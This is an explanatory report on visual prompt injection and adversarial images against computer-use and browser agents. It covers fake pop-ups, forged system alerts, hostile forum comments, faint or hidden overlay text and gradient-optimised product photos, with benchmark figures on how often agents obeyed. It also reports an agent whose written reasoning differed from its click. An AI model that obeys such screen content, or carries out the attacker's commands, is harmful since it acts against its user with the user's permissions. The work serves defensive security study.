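# Adversarial visual inputs that hijack multimodal and computer-use agents

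## How does a screen-reading agent work, and what can an attacker change?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that observes a screen and acts on it by clicking, typing or issuing commands. A browser agent does the same, but only inside a web browser. People give these agents errands, such as reordering printer ink or booking a hotel, and the agent works through websites much as a person would. Each agent is built around a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text.

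A screen-reading agent acts on what appears on the screen, so anyone who supplies part of the screen has some influence over what the agent does. Adversarial visual inputs are pictures, or text drawn into pictures, made to exploit that influence. Computer-vision researchers have studied altered images that fool classifiers since the early 2010s. The consequences are more serious with agents, because an agent that misreads a picture can make a purchase as a result.

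### One step of the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a plain blue mug for under £15, and a shop's results page is open. The agent repeats a screenshot-to-action loop until it finishes. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into four stages, and Anthropic's developer guide for the Claude models, *Computer use tool*, describes much the same loop.

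The cycle begins when software on the user's side takes a screenshot, which it usually shrinks because models accept images only up to a certain size. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) recommends 1280 by 720 pixels as a safe default, and 1920 by 1080 for the company's Opus 4.7 model. To reach the default from a 2560 by 1440 display, the software halves each side.

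The software then sends the model the user's request, the record of earlier steps and the new screenshot. The model returns text, typically a sentence or two of explanation and a proposed action, such as a left click at (412, 388).

Parsing follows. Ordinary code extracts the action and throws the explanation away. Some systems make the model fill in a structured form, and others run pattern matching over free prose. Very little of the response survives this stage. Across four agent set-ups, Han and colleagues traced which parts of the response reached the browser, and found that on average 9.5 tokens out of 88 decided the command. (Tokens are the word fragments in which a model reads and writes.)

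In the last step, execution, the software doubles the coordinates to (824, 776) to match the real display and clicks there. The page changes, and the software takes another screenshot.

The model receives information about a page only through the software, so it has no second source to check a misleading screenshot against. It also may not receive a new screenshot after each action. Claude can return several actions in one turn, such as a click, some typing and a key press. Anthropic advises developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to ask before each one, because a batch can complete a multistep action within a single turn. The screen can also change between the screenshot and the click, an interval security researchers call the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap. The software normally resends the conversation at every step, including earlier screenshots, so a hostile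 image can keep influencing the model after the agent has left the page that contained it.

### What the agent perceives and how it acts

An agent can read a web page as a rendered picture or as page structure, a machine-readable description of the page's elements. Two common forms of this structure are the DOM, which is the browser's full tree of the page, and the accessibility tree, a slimmer version built for screen readers that lists buttons, links and text boxes by role and label. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of how to fingerprint web agents, sorts them by which of these they mainly read. Some agents use only the picture, some use only the structure, and many use both.

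Screenshots work with the widest range of applications. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of desktop, mobile and web tasks, uses them alone for its main results because not every application exposes clean structure. However, agents are less precise when they work from screenshots. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) reports that vision models often miss the 24-pixel day cells in a calendar widget. Vardanyan draws on a year of running a commercial browser agent, and he founded the company that sells it, so he has a product to defend. The accessibility tree gives exact targets and is compact. One form field took over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in the tree. But the tree lacks usable information where developers left a control unlabelled or where the application draws its own interface, as Google Sheets and Figma do.

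Adding the accessibility tree to screenshots helps some models and not others. *ProjGuard* (2026), a paper on safety monitoring, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 completed 61.5% of tasks from screenshots alone and 68.0% with the accessibility tree added. GPT-5.2 completed 59.0% either way.

An agent's inputs also determine how an attacker can reach it. A doctored photo cannot directly affect an agent that reads only page structure, but a written instruction in a comment can. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) note in *Mind the Web* that structure-only agents may miss what an image or advert shows, while agents that combine page structure with visual input handle more pages but give an attacker more channels.

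There is only weak evidence on whether screenshots make an agent easier to hijack. In the one direct comparison found for this report, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), injected content redirected Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9 of 104 runs with the accessibility tree alone and in 11 of 105 with screenshots added, which is not a significant difference. The agent finished fewer than 13% of its legitimate tasks in either condition. The attack also reached the model as text in both conditions, so the results don't show how well attacks embedded in the pixels would work.

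Agents also differ in how they act. Some click at screen coordinates, which requires GUI grounding, or turning a description such as "the Save button" into a point on the screen. Others choose from a candidate set, a labelled list of page elements. Some of these agents draw numbered boxes on the screenshot, and others build the list from the page structure. Playwright, a browser-automation toolkit, uses the page structure. The agent requests a snapshot of the accessibility tree, finds the reference beside "Submit", and passes that reference back with the click.

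Anthropic's *Browser use tool* supports both element references and pixel coordinates. The guide recommends references wherever the accessibility tree is usable, because a reference still works after a layout shift that would leave a coordinate pointing at something else. It recommends coordinates for content that the tree does not describe, including frames that a page embeds from another domain. Adverts commonly come in such frames, so the agent may well have only pixels to go on in the part of the page that an outsider has bought.

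Candidate sets also complicate attacks, because the numbering depends on the page's order at that moment. "Click [7]" can select the attacker's mug on one visit and a rival's on the next.

### From pixels to tokens

A VLM cuts an image into square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, called a visual token, which sits in the same sequence as the user's text tokens. Claude's patches measure 28 by 28 pixels. Anthropic's *Vision* gives the count as ⌈width/28⌉ × ⌈height/28⌉, which for a 1280 by 720 screenshot is 46 × 26 = 1,196 tokens. OpenAI uses 32-pixel patches for its current models, including GPT-6 Astra, so the same screenshot needs 40 × 23 = 920 tokens.

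A product thumbnail of 200 by 200 pixels covers 40,000 of the screenshot's 921,600 pixels, or about 4.3%. It touches between 64 and 81 patches of the 28-pixel grid, depending on its position. Patches at its edges contain both the attacker's pixels and the shop's.

The model then computes a probability for each possible next token. This computation is smooth enough that anyone with the model's weights can calculate how slightly brightening one pixel would change the probability of a given output. An attacker can use such calculations to optimise an adversarial perturbation, a small pixel change that alters what the model outputs.

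The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. Attackers set it to keep the picture looking normal. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, an image $v$ and a change $\delta$, Han and colleagues write the altered image as

$$\mathrm{clip}\big(v + \mathrm{clip}(\delta, -\varepsilon, \varepsilon),\, 0,\, 1\big)$$

where the inner clip enforces the budget and the outer one keeps every value a legal colour. The standard method for finding $\delta$ is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a loss $L$ that falls as the model comes closer to the output the attacker wants, then repeats one update many times:

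$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L),\, -\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to lower the loss. The attacker takes a small step of size $\alpha$ in that direction, then clips the perturbation to keep it within the budget.

A common limit on the change to each colour value is ε = 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. A mid-grey value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136, which a shopper would probably not notice. But a 200 by 200 colour thumbnail holds 120,000 such values, and the optimiser can set each one separately. On retail tasks, Han and colleagues' WebMirage attack made the agent click the attacker's item 73.2% of the time at 8/255, 93.8% at 16/255 and 98.9% at 32/255, averaged over five open-weight models. Most of their other results use 16/255,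 twice the common limit.

### What an attack success rate counts

An attack is white-box if the attacker has the target model's weights and black-box if not. The weights of the leading commercial models are private, so an attacker who wants to use gradients against them has to build the attack on another model and hope it transfers. Han and colleagues found that transfer depends heavily on how closely related the models are. Images optimised on one model succeeded 81.2% to 93.5% of the time on close relatives, such as a later version, and 4.5% to 23.8% on models from a different family. All of these were open models, most of them a generation or more behind the current frontier.

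Researchers usually measure these attacks by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Success can be counted when the model writes the attacker's answer, the parser extracts the attacker's action, the browser clicks the attacker's chosen item, or the shop takes the payment, and the rate can differ greatly from one point to the next. When Han and colleagues adapted three earlier attacks to their own task and counted only executed clicks, the best of them averaged 17.4%, against 91.9% for their own attack, WebMirage. Attacks tend to do badly when someone else adapts them to a new task, so the gap probably overstates WebMirage's advantage somewhat. With one agent framework, they followed the task to its end, and WebMirage's rate fell only from 90.0% at the click to 86.9% for a completed purchase, booking or choice of provider.

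They also kept only tasks that the agent completed correctly without an attack and in which it had chosen an item other than the attacker's. This isolates the attack's effect, but it doesn't show how likely the attack is to succeed on an arbitrary shopping task.

### Who can change what

Attackers differ in how much of the screen they hold.

| Who | Can change | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Forum user | Their own post, comment or uploaded picture | The rest of the page, its layout, its code |
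| Seller | Product photo, title, description | Which rival products appear, and in what order |
| Advertiser | The advert, the page behind it, partly who receives it | The page around the advert |
| Site owner | Everything on the page, its code, when it changes | The user's request, the agent's software, the model |
| Malicious software on the device | The screenshot, the parsed action, perhaps the request itself | A model that runs on someone else's server |

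Shapira and colleagues study an attacker with less access, who can post comments or reviews, buy adverts, or edit shared documents, but cannot run code or observe the agent's reasoning. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, a Microsoft study by Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025), covers attackers with more access, including to a page's scripts, overlays that cover one element with another, and linked files. Both studies exclude malware, since neither lets the attacker compromise the agent's own software. That seems right, because a program that already runs with the user's privileges can often buy the mug without fooling the model.

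The WebMirage attacker has the model's weights and the agent's code while making the image, but controls only that one picture once it is on the page. This is the level of access a seller has. Some other published attacks perturb the whole rendered page, which requires a site owner's access. The difference matters a lot when interpreting a success rate, because almost anyone can list a product, while far fewer people run a shop that the user already trusts.

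### Three kinds of attack

Visual prompt injection puts instructions in an image or on a screen as readable text, which the agent sees and may obey. The attacker needs neither access to the model nor optimisation. Pop-up attacks, which put the instruction in a fake dialog box, are one example. Jones and colleagues point out that such an instruction gets past filters on typed text because it arrives "through the pixels".

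An attacker can also perturb an image to force a chosen output, without putting any words in the picture. The attacker picks the exact text the model should produce, such as a command to click a particular label, and runs PGD until the model assigns that text a high probability. Malicious image patches, which are small altered regions that make an agent issue a command the attacker chose, work this way.

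In a misrecognition attack, the attacker perturbs a picture until the model mistakes the object in it for another, such as a chipped brown mug for the plain blue one the user wanted. The attack uses no instruction and has no fixed output. The agent still follows the user's request, but it is wrong about what the picture shows. One of the attacks that Han and colleagues re-tested works this way, by pulling the image's internal representation, or the caption that a model writes for it, towards something else.

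These categories can be hard to tell apart in practice. WebMirage optimises the output tokens, so it belongs with the forced outputs, but it looks like misrecognition because the agent picks the wrong product from a list. The attacker's objective distinguishes the categories, and it matters for defence. A filter that looks for instructions can find the words in a fake dialog box but will miss a doctored photo of a mug, which contains no such words.

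### Content is not the prompt

The attacker has to prepare an image without knowing what the user will ask for, what the agent will already have done or what will surround the image on the page. The user, who is the victim, writes the prompt. Someone who tries to talk a chatbot into misbehaving writes the prompt themselves and can revise it after each reply.

The WebMirage objective puts this handicap into the mathematics. Instead of minimising the loss on one screenshot, it minimises the average over many plausible pages:

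$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{k,\,z}\big[L(\text{page with the image in slot } k \text{ beside neighbours } z)\big]$$

Each simulated page also gets its own candidate numbering, so the optimisation targets whichever label the attacker's item carries on that page. Averaging over simulated pages appears to matter a lot. The misrecognition attack, which was optimised on a single screenshot, succeeded in 8.0% to 19.7% of attempts when the page kept that screenshot's arrangement, and in at most 5.5% once the items moved or the neighbouring items changed. The same changes lowered WebMirage's success rate by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points on retail, accommodation and tutoring sites, and by 5.2 to 8.1 points on home services sites, where listings often have smaller thumbnails.

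In other respects, attacking through content works better. One listing reaches every agent that loads the page, and the attacker never has to contact a user. The agent usually acts in the user's logged-in session, as Jones and colleagues assume, so a hijacked click has the user's permissions. The model also receives the user's request and the screenshot as tokens in one sequence. Developers train models to rank the request above anything on the page, but training makes this likely, not certain. Anthropic warns customers that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in web pages or images even when they conflict with its instructions.

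## Do pop-ups and written instructions on a page take over agents?

Pop-ups and written instructions on a page often take over agents. The simplest attack on a screen-reading agent is to write an instruction where the agent will read it. Researchers have redirected every model they have tried this on, with success rates from a few per cent to 100%. The rates vary widely partly because researchers give the attacker very different amounts of control and count success in different ways.

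### The 2024 pop-up experiments

Much of the later work builds on *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024), which added fake pop-ups to two existing test environments. OSWorld sets desktop tasks on a virtual machine, and VisualWebArena sets tasks on replica websites. The experiment used 50 easy tasks from OSWorld and 72 from VisualWebArena, with agents built on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some agents worked from plain screenshots. Others received the accessibility tree and a screenshot with numbered labels, and chose from a set of candidate elements.

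Each pop-up had up to four parts. A headline, by default a short summary of the user's request, was meant to catch the agent's attention. An instruction specified where to click, and a banner reading "OK" made the pop-up look like a button. For agents that read the accessibility tree, alternative text (the description a page attaches to an image) repeated the headline and instruction.

The attack success rate, the share of steps with a pop-up on screen in which the agent clicked it, averaged 86%. It was 92.7% on OSWorld and 73.1% on VisualWebArena. Mean task success fell from about 35% without pop-ups to about 18% with them, a relative drop of 47%. This drop understates the harm because the test software discarded every click on a pop-up and let the agent continue. On a real page, the first click could open a malicious site.

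The default pop-up is designed for an attacker who knows the user's request, which a seller or advertiser normally doesn't. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed one part of the pop-up at a time, testing GPT-4 Turbo on OSWorld and GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. The table gives the percentage of pop-up steps on which the agent clicked.

| Version | OSWorld, plain screenshots | OSWorld, labelled | VisualWebArena, labelled |
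|---|---|---|---|
| Default pop-up | 93.3 | 91.8 | 62.1 |
| Blank pop-up | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Half the size | 87.4 | 90.1 | 60.0 |
| Headline guesses the request from the screen | 53.9 | 34.4 | 8.0 |
| Headline is a fake virus warning | 90.0 | 58.3 | 1.1 |
| "Click here", without coordinates | 11.3 | 72.8 | 58.4 |
| Default, but system prompt says to ignore pop-ups | 95.9 | 93.4 | 60.3 |
| Default, but system prompt also says to ignore on-screen click instructions | 52.0 | 72.3 | 60.2 |

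A blank pop-up distracted almost none of the agents, which shows that they were following the words. Knowing the user's request helped the attacker a great deal, and knowing how the agent worked helped less, with one exception. The screenshot agents of 2024 were so bad at GUI grounding that they usually couldn't find the pop-up unless it gave its own coordinates. This is presumably less of an obstacle now that models are better at locating things on a screen.

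Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups made little difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the agents could not tell a pop-up from the rest of the page. A more specific prompt helped the screenshot agents, but an agent that obeyed it would also ignore legitimate dialogs. Repeating the warning at every step worked better, but the agent still clicked a pop-up at least once in 32% of tasks, and in 44% after the researchers slightly reworded the pop-up.

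In some runs the agent's written reasoning was correct, but it clicked in the wrong place. On an airline's site, one agent wrote that it would click the departure field, then gave coordinates influenced by the pop-up. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would have missed this error.

### Do newer models still fall for it?

Pop-ups rarely took over agents in one re-test, but the low success rates probably reflect how the re-test was done more than any progress in the models. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran the pop-up attack against GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and recorded success rates of 3.1% and 2.5%. It counted a success only when the agent chose the exact action and page element the attacker wanted. Under the same rule, the attack succeeded only 3.7% to 9.8% of the time even against four small open models from 2024 and 2025.

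*MMA-SafetyBench* (2026) provides evidence in the other direction. Wang, Cui and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, using a benchmark of 1,083 trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent's work) covering websites, desktops, phones, documents and video. At a chosen step, they replaced what the agent saw with a version containing a forged system alert, permission request or official stamp. On the desktop, GPT-5 chose the forged button in 75.1% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 73.7% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 42.6%. On websites, the rates were 44.0%, 27.5% and 30.5%, respectively. The highest rate in the benchmark was 87.96%, for the open model GLM-4.6V on video.

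There are two reasons to discount these numbers a little. For websites, desktops and phones, success meant that the model predicted a click inside the forged button, but nobody executed the click. The original system prompts also encouraged the agents to comply. The desktop prompt told them to trust on-screen prompts as necessary steps, and the phone prompt let them resolve urgent dialogs without asking the user. When Wang and colleagues removed those lines and told the models to treat screen content as evidence, not as higher-priority instructions, the mean success rate fell only from 55.2% to 50.6%, so the original wording explains a small part of the result.

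I think the larger caveat for the desktop figures is the attacker's level of access. Replacing the agent's view with one that contains a fake system dialog is close to what malicious software on the device could do. A web page can draw a convincing dialog, but only inside the browser window.

 The desktop set also draws its 209 trajectories from only 42 distinct tasks.

Prompting helped more here than it had in 2024. A short rule placed ahead of the system prompt, telling the model to refuse malicious or illegal activity, cut the mean rate from 55.2% to 19.5% and lowered it for every model in every setting. Newer models may follow such rules better. But many of the forged alerts asked for openly destructive actions, such as wiping a device, and Wang and colleagues fixed the alerts' wording in advance. An adaptive attacker who knew about the rule would ask for something that looked harmless.

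### Attempting an attack and completing it

In one desktop run, a forged window asked the agent to authorise access to a database. The model replied that it would click the authorise button but gave coordinates outside it, so the attack failed by the click measure. Wang and colleagues also report a broader measure, the semantic compromise rate, which counts runs like this one. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the desktop, it was 78.95%, against 42.58% for clicks on target. The broader measure overstates how often the agent obeyed, because it also counts runs in which the agent merely abandoned the user's task.

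*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) separates attempted attacks from completed ones more cleanly. Its test environment connects a virtual desktop to replicas of a discussion forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. The attacker can only write text where users normally can, such as in a forum comment or a chat message. The user asks for an ordinary task, such as installing software, and the attacker's text presents a harmful command as a required first step. Nine user goals, 24 attacker goals and four variants of each pairing make 864 test cases. Scripts check whether the harm occurred, which gives the completion rate. A language model reads the record of each run and judges whether the agent tried to carry out the attack, which gives the attempt rate.

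GPT-4o attempted the attacker's task in 92.5% of cases and completed it in 66.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Anthropic's computer-use tools, attempted 64.4% and completed 42.9%. The gap between attempts and completions depended mostly on how hard the attacker's task was. Deleting a file takes one command, and when GPT-4o attempted file-sharing attacks of this kind, it completed nearly all of them. Stealing a file requires finding it, copying its contents and sending them somewhere. On the forum, GPT-4o attempted 88.3% of the theft tasks and completed none.

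Liao and colleagues ran each case three times and counted the attack as successful if it worked in any run, which raises the reported rates considerably. If the runs were independent, a 30% success rate per run would be reported as 66%. They weren't fully independent, since some attacks worked every time, so GPT-4o's rate for a single run lies between 30% and 66%.

OpenAI's Operator did much better, attempting 14.1% of the attacks and completing 7.6%. It asks the user to confirm critical actions and pauses when it detects a possible injection. The researchers assumed the user would always stop an attack at that point. When they instead gave Operator permission to proceed, as an inattentive user might, the rates rose to 47.8% and 30.9%.

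An agent that avoids an attack only because it lacks the skill to carry it out will become more dangerous as it improves. To test for this, Liao and colleagues took 50 of the most effective attacks from their earlier tests and made agents start from the beginning of the task. The agents had to find the hostile page, whereas in the main experiment they started on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out half of the attacks. In 15 of the other cases it never reached the right page, and in seven it tried the attacker's task and failed. Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable agent, had few such failures and completed the attack in 38 of 46 cases, or 83%. Opus 4.6 completed 25 of 50. In the other 25 it identified the injection and kept to the user's request, which Opus 4.5 had done only three times. Because Opus 4.6 resisted by recognising the attacks, its resistance should survive further gains in skill.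 Neither 83% nor 50% estimates the risk from an ordinary comment on an ordinary forum, because the test used only highly effective attacks.

Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, also record both attempt and completion rates. They built 306 test cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. The attacker knows nothing about the user or the agent and delivers instructions through pop-up adverts, messages or emails. Three language models vote on whether the agent attempted the malicious task and whether it completed it. Each cell below gives the percentage attempted, then the percentage completed.

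| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 5.6 / 4.4 | 17.8 / 12.2 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 53.9 / 51.3 | 46.2 / 44.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 47.8 / 31.7 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser agent | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 96.5 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 41.7 / 36.7 |
| GPT-5, browser agent | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 100 / 96.5 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |

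The figures of 51% for computer-use agents and 100% for browser agents are the highest completion rates on any single platform. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to defences in Anthropic's computer-use framework that the open-source browser framework lacks. Those defences probably explain some of it, but the two groups also faced different test cases, and the browser agents could also read the hostile text in the page's HTML. On the messaging service, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed more attacks as a computer-use agent (46.2%) than as a browser agent (16.7%).

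In these tests, a defensive system prompt lowered the rates for some combinations of model and platform and raised them for others.

### Attackers who control only their own content

Two unrelated papers from 2026 share the name *MIRAGE*, and both restrict the attacker to content that an ordinary outsider can supply. In one, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) study phone apps, where the attacker can write a review, comment, message or profile but change nothing else. They collected 96 screenshots from ten apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp and TikTok. Software located the text that users control, a language model wrote a lure to fit it, and an image-editing model drew the lure in the app's own style. This produced 1,111 samples covering 11 attacker goals.

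GPT-4o-mini and four open models took the attacker's chosen action in 23.0% to 30.2% of samples. Each test used one screenshot and one predicted action, so the rates don't show what would happen over a whole task. There was also no matching test on clean screenshots. Agents sometimes wait or tap the wrong thing without any attack, so some of the counted actions must be ordinary errors.

The attacker's goal affected the success rate far more than the choice of model. Attacks that asked the agent to wait or follow a link worked up to 88% of the time, presumably because such requests look like normal app guidance. Attempts to make the agent go back, hold down a button or type something succeeded least often. Success rates also varied by app, from 20% on TikTok to 43% on Amazon, where user-written text fills more of the screen.

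Guo and colleagues also asked whether a filter for visual quality could catch such attacks, and found that realism did not predict success. They scored 200 samples for realism and compared the scores with how many of the five models each sample had fooled. The rank correlation was effectively zero (−0.03), and attacks that fooled most models had the same average realism score as those that fooled few. AgentHazard, an earlier attack on phone agents, looked less realistic to human raters (2.52 out of 5, against 3.02 for Guo's attacks) but succeeded 5 to 21 percentage points more often on the three apps both studies covered.

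This makes sense if agents respond to what the text proposes and largely ignore whether it looks genuine. However, the realism scores were unreliable. A language model assigned them, and they correlated only weakly (0.29) with the scores of human raters, who barely agreed with one another. Such noise pulls any correlation towards zero. The researchers had also discarded the worst-looking samples, which narrowed the range of scores. The result is good evidence that a filter for ugly or odd-looking screenshots would miss many effective attacks. It is weaker evidence that appearance never matters, and appearance certainly matters if a person is watching.

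Dai and colleagues study web pages on which the attacker controls one region of about 300 by 300 pixels, such as an advert or a merchant's picture. Unlike the other attacks here, theirs contains no readable instruction. An image generator redraws the picture, guided by gradients from the target model, to make the model produce an output the attacker chose. Changing the darkest pixels by up to 16/255 adds further control. The attacker needs the model's weights and about an hour per image.

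They tested it on 163 tasks with SeeAct, an agent framework that first describes its next action in words and then matches the description to a page element. With four small open models, the attack made the agent produce the attacker's description in 95.0% to 98.3% of cases and take the intended action on the intended element in 70.2% to 97.2%. When one of those models ran in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, the attack succeeded 98.5% of the time. The rates fell when the agent's screen resolution differed from the one the attacker had prepared for.

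When an attacker lacks the target model's weights, optimised images mostly lose their advantage over written text. Images optimised on an open model succeeded 8.4% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 13.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Plain written text in the same region succeeded 13.5% of the time on GPT-5.4, and a version telling the model to disregard its context succeeded 12.3% of the time on Gemini.

### What makes a written instruction work

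The clearest support is for the idea that attacks work better when they fit the user's task. Cao and colleagues tested this directly with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the email platform. The agent attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, compared with 16.67% when the user asked for a summary. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so an instruction to send one more is a small departure from the task. The pop-up headlines of 2024 show the same effect, since they became much less effective once the attacker had to guess the user's request.

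An attacker can often match an injected instruction to the user's task without knowing the user. Most agents that open a forum thread about installing a program are there to install it, so a comment in that thread can present a harmful command as part of the installation. Liao and colleagues build this match into their tests, and their success rates therefore apply to agents already doing the relevant task. They also found that attacks succeeded less often when the user's request was more specific, perhaps because specific requests leave fewer choices for the page to influence.

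However, a mismatch between the injected instructions and the user's task doesn't reliably protect an agent. Cao and colleagues' BBC task asked only for a news summary. On this task, the two computer-use agents attempted few of the attacks, but the browser agents attempted at least 94.7% of them.

An attack's size and position seem to matter less than the channel it comes through. Halving the size of a pop-up lowered its success rate by at most six percentage points. Putting the hostile message first or last in an inbox had no consistent effect, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable to late messages and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to early ones. In Liao and colleagues' tests, attacks worked best through the chat service, and they suggest that models may trust a direct message more than a public comment. But sending data is also more natural in a chat, so their results don't show whether trust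 explains the difference.

Text that looks authoritative can help an attack, but its effect depends on where it appears. Forged system alerts worked well on Wang and colleagues' desktops. When Guo and colleagues replaced their tailored lures with fixed templates that read like system banners, success fell from 33% to 21% on GPT-4o-mini and from 24% to 10% on the largest Qwen model they tested. A system warning is out of place in the middle of a product review. Labels that reduce authority also have a limited effect. Replacing "OK" with "ADVERTISEMENT" on the 2024 pop-ups lowered the click rate of screenshot agents from 93.3% to 66.5%.

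## Can text be hidden from the user and still read by the agent?

A user watching the screen can spot a fake dialog box or a hostile comment, so attackers have a reason to hide their instructions. They can print the text very faintly, put it where a phone's display has no visible pixels, or build it into a picture so that it becomes legible only after software shrinks the picture. For the attack to work, the agent must also obey the text, but most of the experiments measured only whether a model could read it.

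### Faint text on a page

When software draws text at opacity α, each pixel becomes a mixture of the text and whatever lies behind it:

$$\text{new value} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{background} + \alpha\times\text{text colour}$$

Black text at 2% opacity on a white page has a pixel value of about 250 (0.98 × 255), five levels below the page's 255. A reader could easily miss that difference, but the model receives the pixel values themselves, and the same difference along every stroke forms a regular pattern. The change would fit within the 8/255 limit commonly used for adversarial perturbations.

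In October 2025, the browser company Brave found this weakness in Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask its assistant about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib describe hiding instructions in an image as faint light-blue text on yellow. When a user took a screenshot of the page, the assistant treated the hidden text as commands and carried them out with its browser tools. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib suspect that Comet ran text recognition on the screenshot and passed the result to the model without separating it from the user's question, but they couldn't confirm this because Comet is not open source.

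This is a single demonstration, and Chaikin and Kaul Sahib give no success rate. They also did not test whether people noticed the text. The attack works only if the user takes a screenshot of the page containing the text. Brave is also building a rival assistant.

Brave reported the screenshot flaw on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October, without mentioning a fix. Perplexity's statement that a Comet vulnerability "is fixed" referred to an earlier flaw, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Brave had disclosed that flaw in August, in Chaikin and Kaul Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*, and it involved instructions in the page's text, not its pixels. Brave later added that attackers could get around the August fixes, according to Willison (2025) in *8 posts tagged “perplexity”*. On 22 October Perplexity's security team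 called prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry".

### Invisible overlays on Android phones

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, measured how faint text can be before models stop reading it. (This is not the Zhang group that ran the 2024 pop-up experiments.) They studied five open-source phone agents, which run on a computer and control an Android phone through its debugging connection. The attacker's app, installed on the same phone, covers the screen with a transparent window and writes its text there. The window lets touches through, so the phone works normally.

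The overlay attack has these requirements:

- The user has installed the malicious app.
- The app holds Android's SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW permission, which lets it draw over other apps.
- USB or Wi-Fi debugging is on, which these agents need anyway.

The attacker doesn't need root access. The overlay does need a privileged permission, though Zhang, Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that a malicious app can hijack agents without any. The only one of their seven attacks that needs no permission eavesdrops on text that some agents type. Their fake login screen needs access to Android's accessibility service, and tampering with saved screenshots needs storage access.

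Users may grant the overlay permission without much thought. Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues argued in *Cloak and Dagger* (2017) that users and security researchers had badly underestimated what apps could do with it. An agent makes the permission more useful to an attacker. Android normally stops one app from operating another, so an app that can only draw on the screen has little control over a banking app. But if an agent obeys instructions in the overlay, the app that drew it can get the agent to tap the banking app's buttons.

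The researchers wrote a harmless sentence on the screen at opacities from 2% to 20% and asked six models to read it, 20 times at each level. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read it every time, and the other two missed it only occasionally. At 2% opacity, the six models together read it correctly in 117 of 120 attempts.

These results don't show that users cannot see the text. Zhang, Xie and colleagues take roughly 5% opacity as the limit of human vision, citing a 1968 study, and did not test any viewers. Under good conditions, people can detect contrasts below 1% in patterns of a suitable size. A careful user with a bright screen might therefore notice text at 5%, or even 2%, though someone who has handed the phone to an agent is probably not looking that carefully.

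They also don't show that agents obey the text. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) tested models on pictures of a tiger with an instruction printed on them in plain view. Every model could read the instruction, but only the larger ones, such as GPT-4o and the 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, followed it. Zhang, Xie and colleagues do describe one case in which an agent, AppAgent, obeyed a faint notice. The notice made it wait before its next screenshot, which gave the malicious app time to alter that screenshot. The altered picture then led the agent to run a command on the user's computer. They report no success rate for the whole attack.

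A second method avoids the question of eyesight altogether. Many phones have rounded screens, but a screenshot is a full rectangle, so it includes corner pixels that the display never shows. For a corner of radius $R$, the hidden strip at a distance $y$ from the top edge has width

$$w = R - \sqrt{R^2 - (R-y)^2}$$

On a Google Pixel 4, the corner radius $R$ is 132 pixels. Twelve pixels down, the hidden strip is 132 − √(132² − 120²) ≈ 77 pixels wide, enough for a few small words. All five agents read a short command that the researchers placed there. The area around a front camera has similar space. An agent's software could blank out these regions before the model receives the screenshot and lose almost nothing.

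Zhang, Xie and colleagues also hid text by changing an image's colour but not its brightness, because people are much less sensitive to small changes in colour. Claude Opus 4.5 read text that shifted the colour channels by 2 levels out of 255, while a small phone model needed shifts of up to 15. They suggest that attackers could send such images through messaging apps, with no malicious app on the phone. They did not test this, and it may not work well, because messaging apps usually compress pictures and JPEG compression discards fine colour detail first.

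### Text that appears when an image shrinks

If software shrinks an image after the user has seen it, the user and the model can see different things.

The simplest method is nearest-neighbour scaling, in which each pixel of the small image copies a single pixel of the large one. Take a 12 by 12 image in which nearly every pixel is light grey (value 200), and shrink it to 3 by 3. The large image divides into nine blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. Suppose the software copies the pixel in the third row and third column of each block. It reads 9 of the 144 pixels and ignores the other 135. An attacker who knows this sets five of those nine pixels to black (marked #):

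```
. . . . . . . . . . . .
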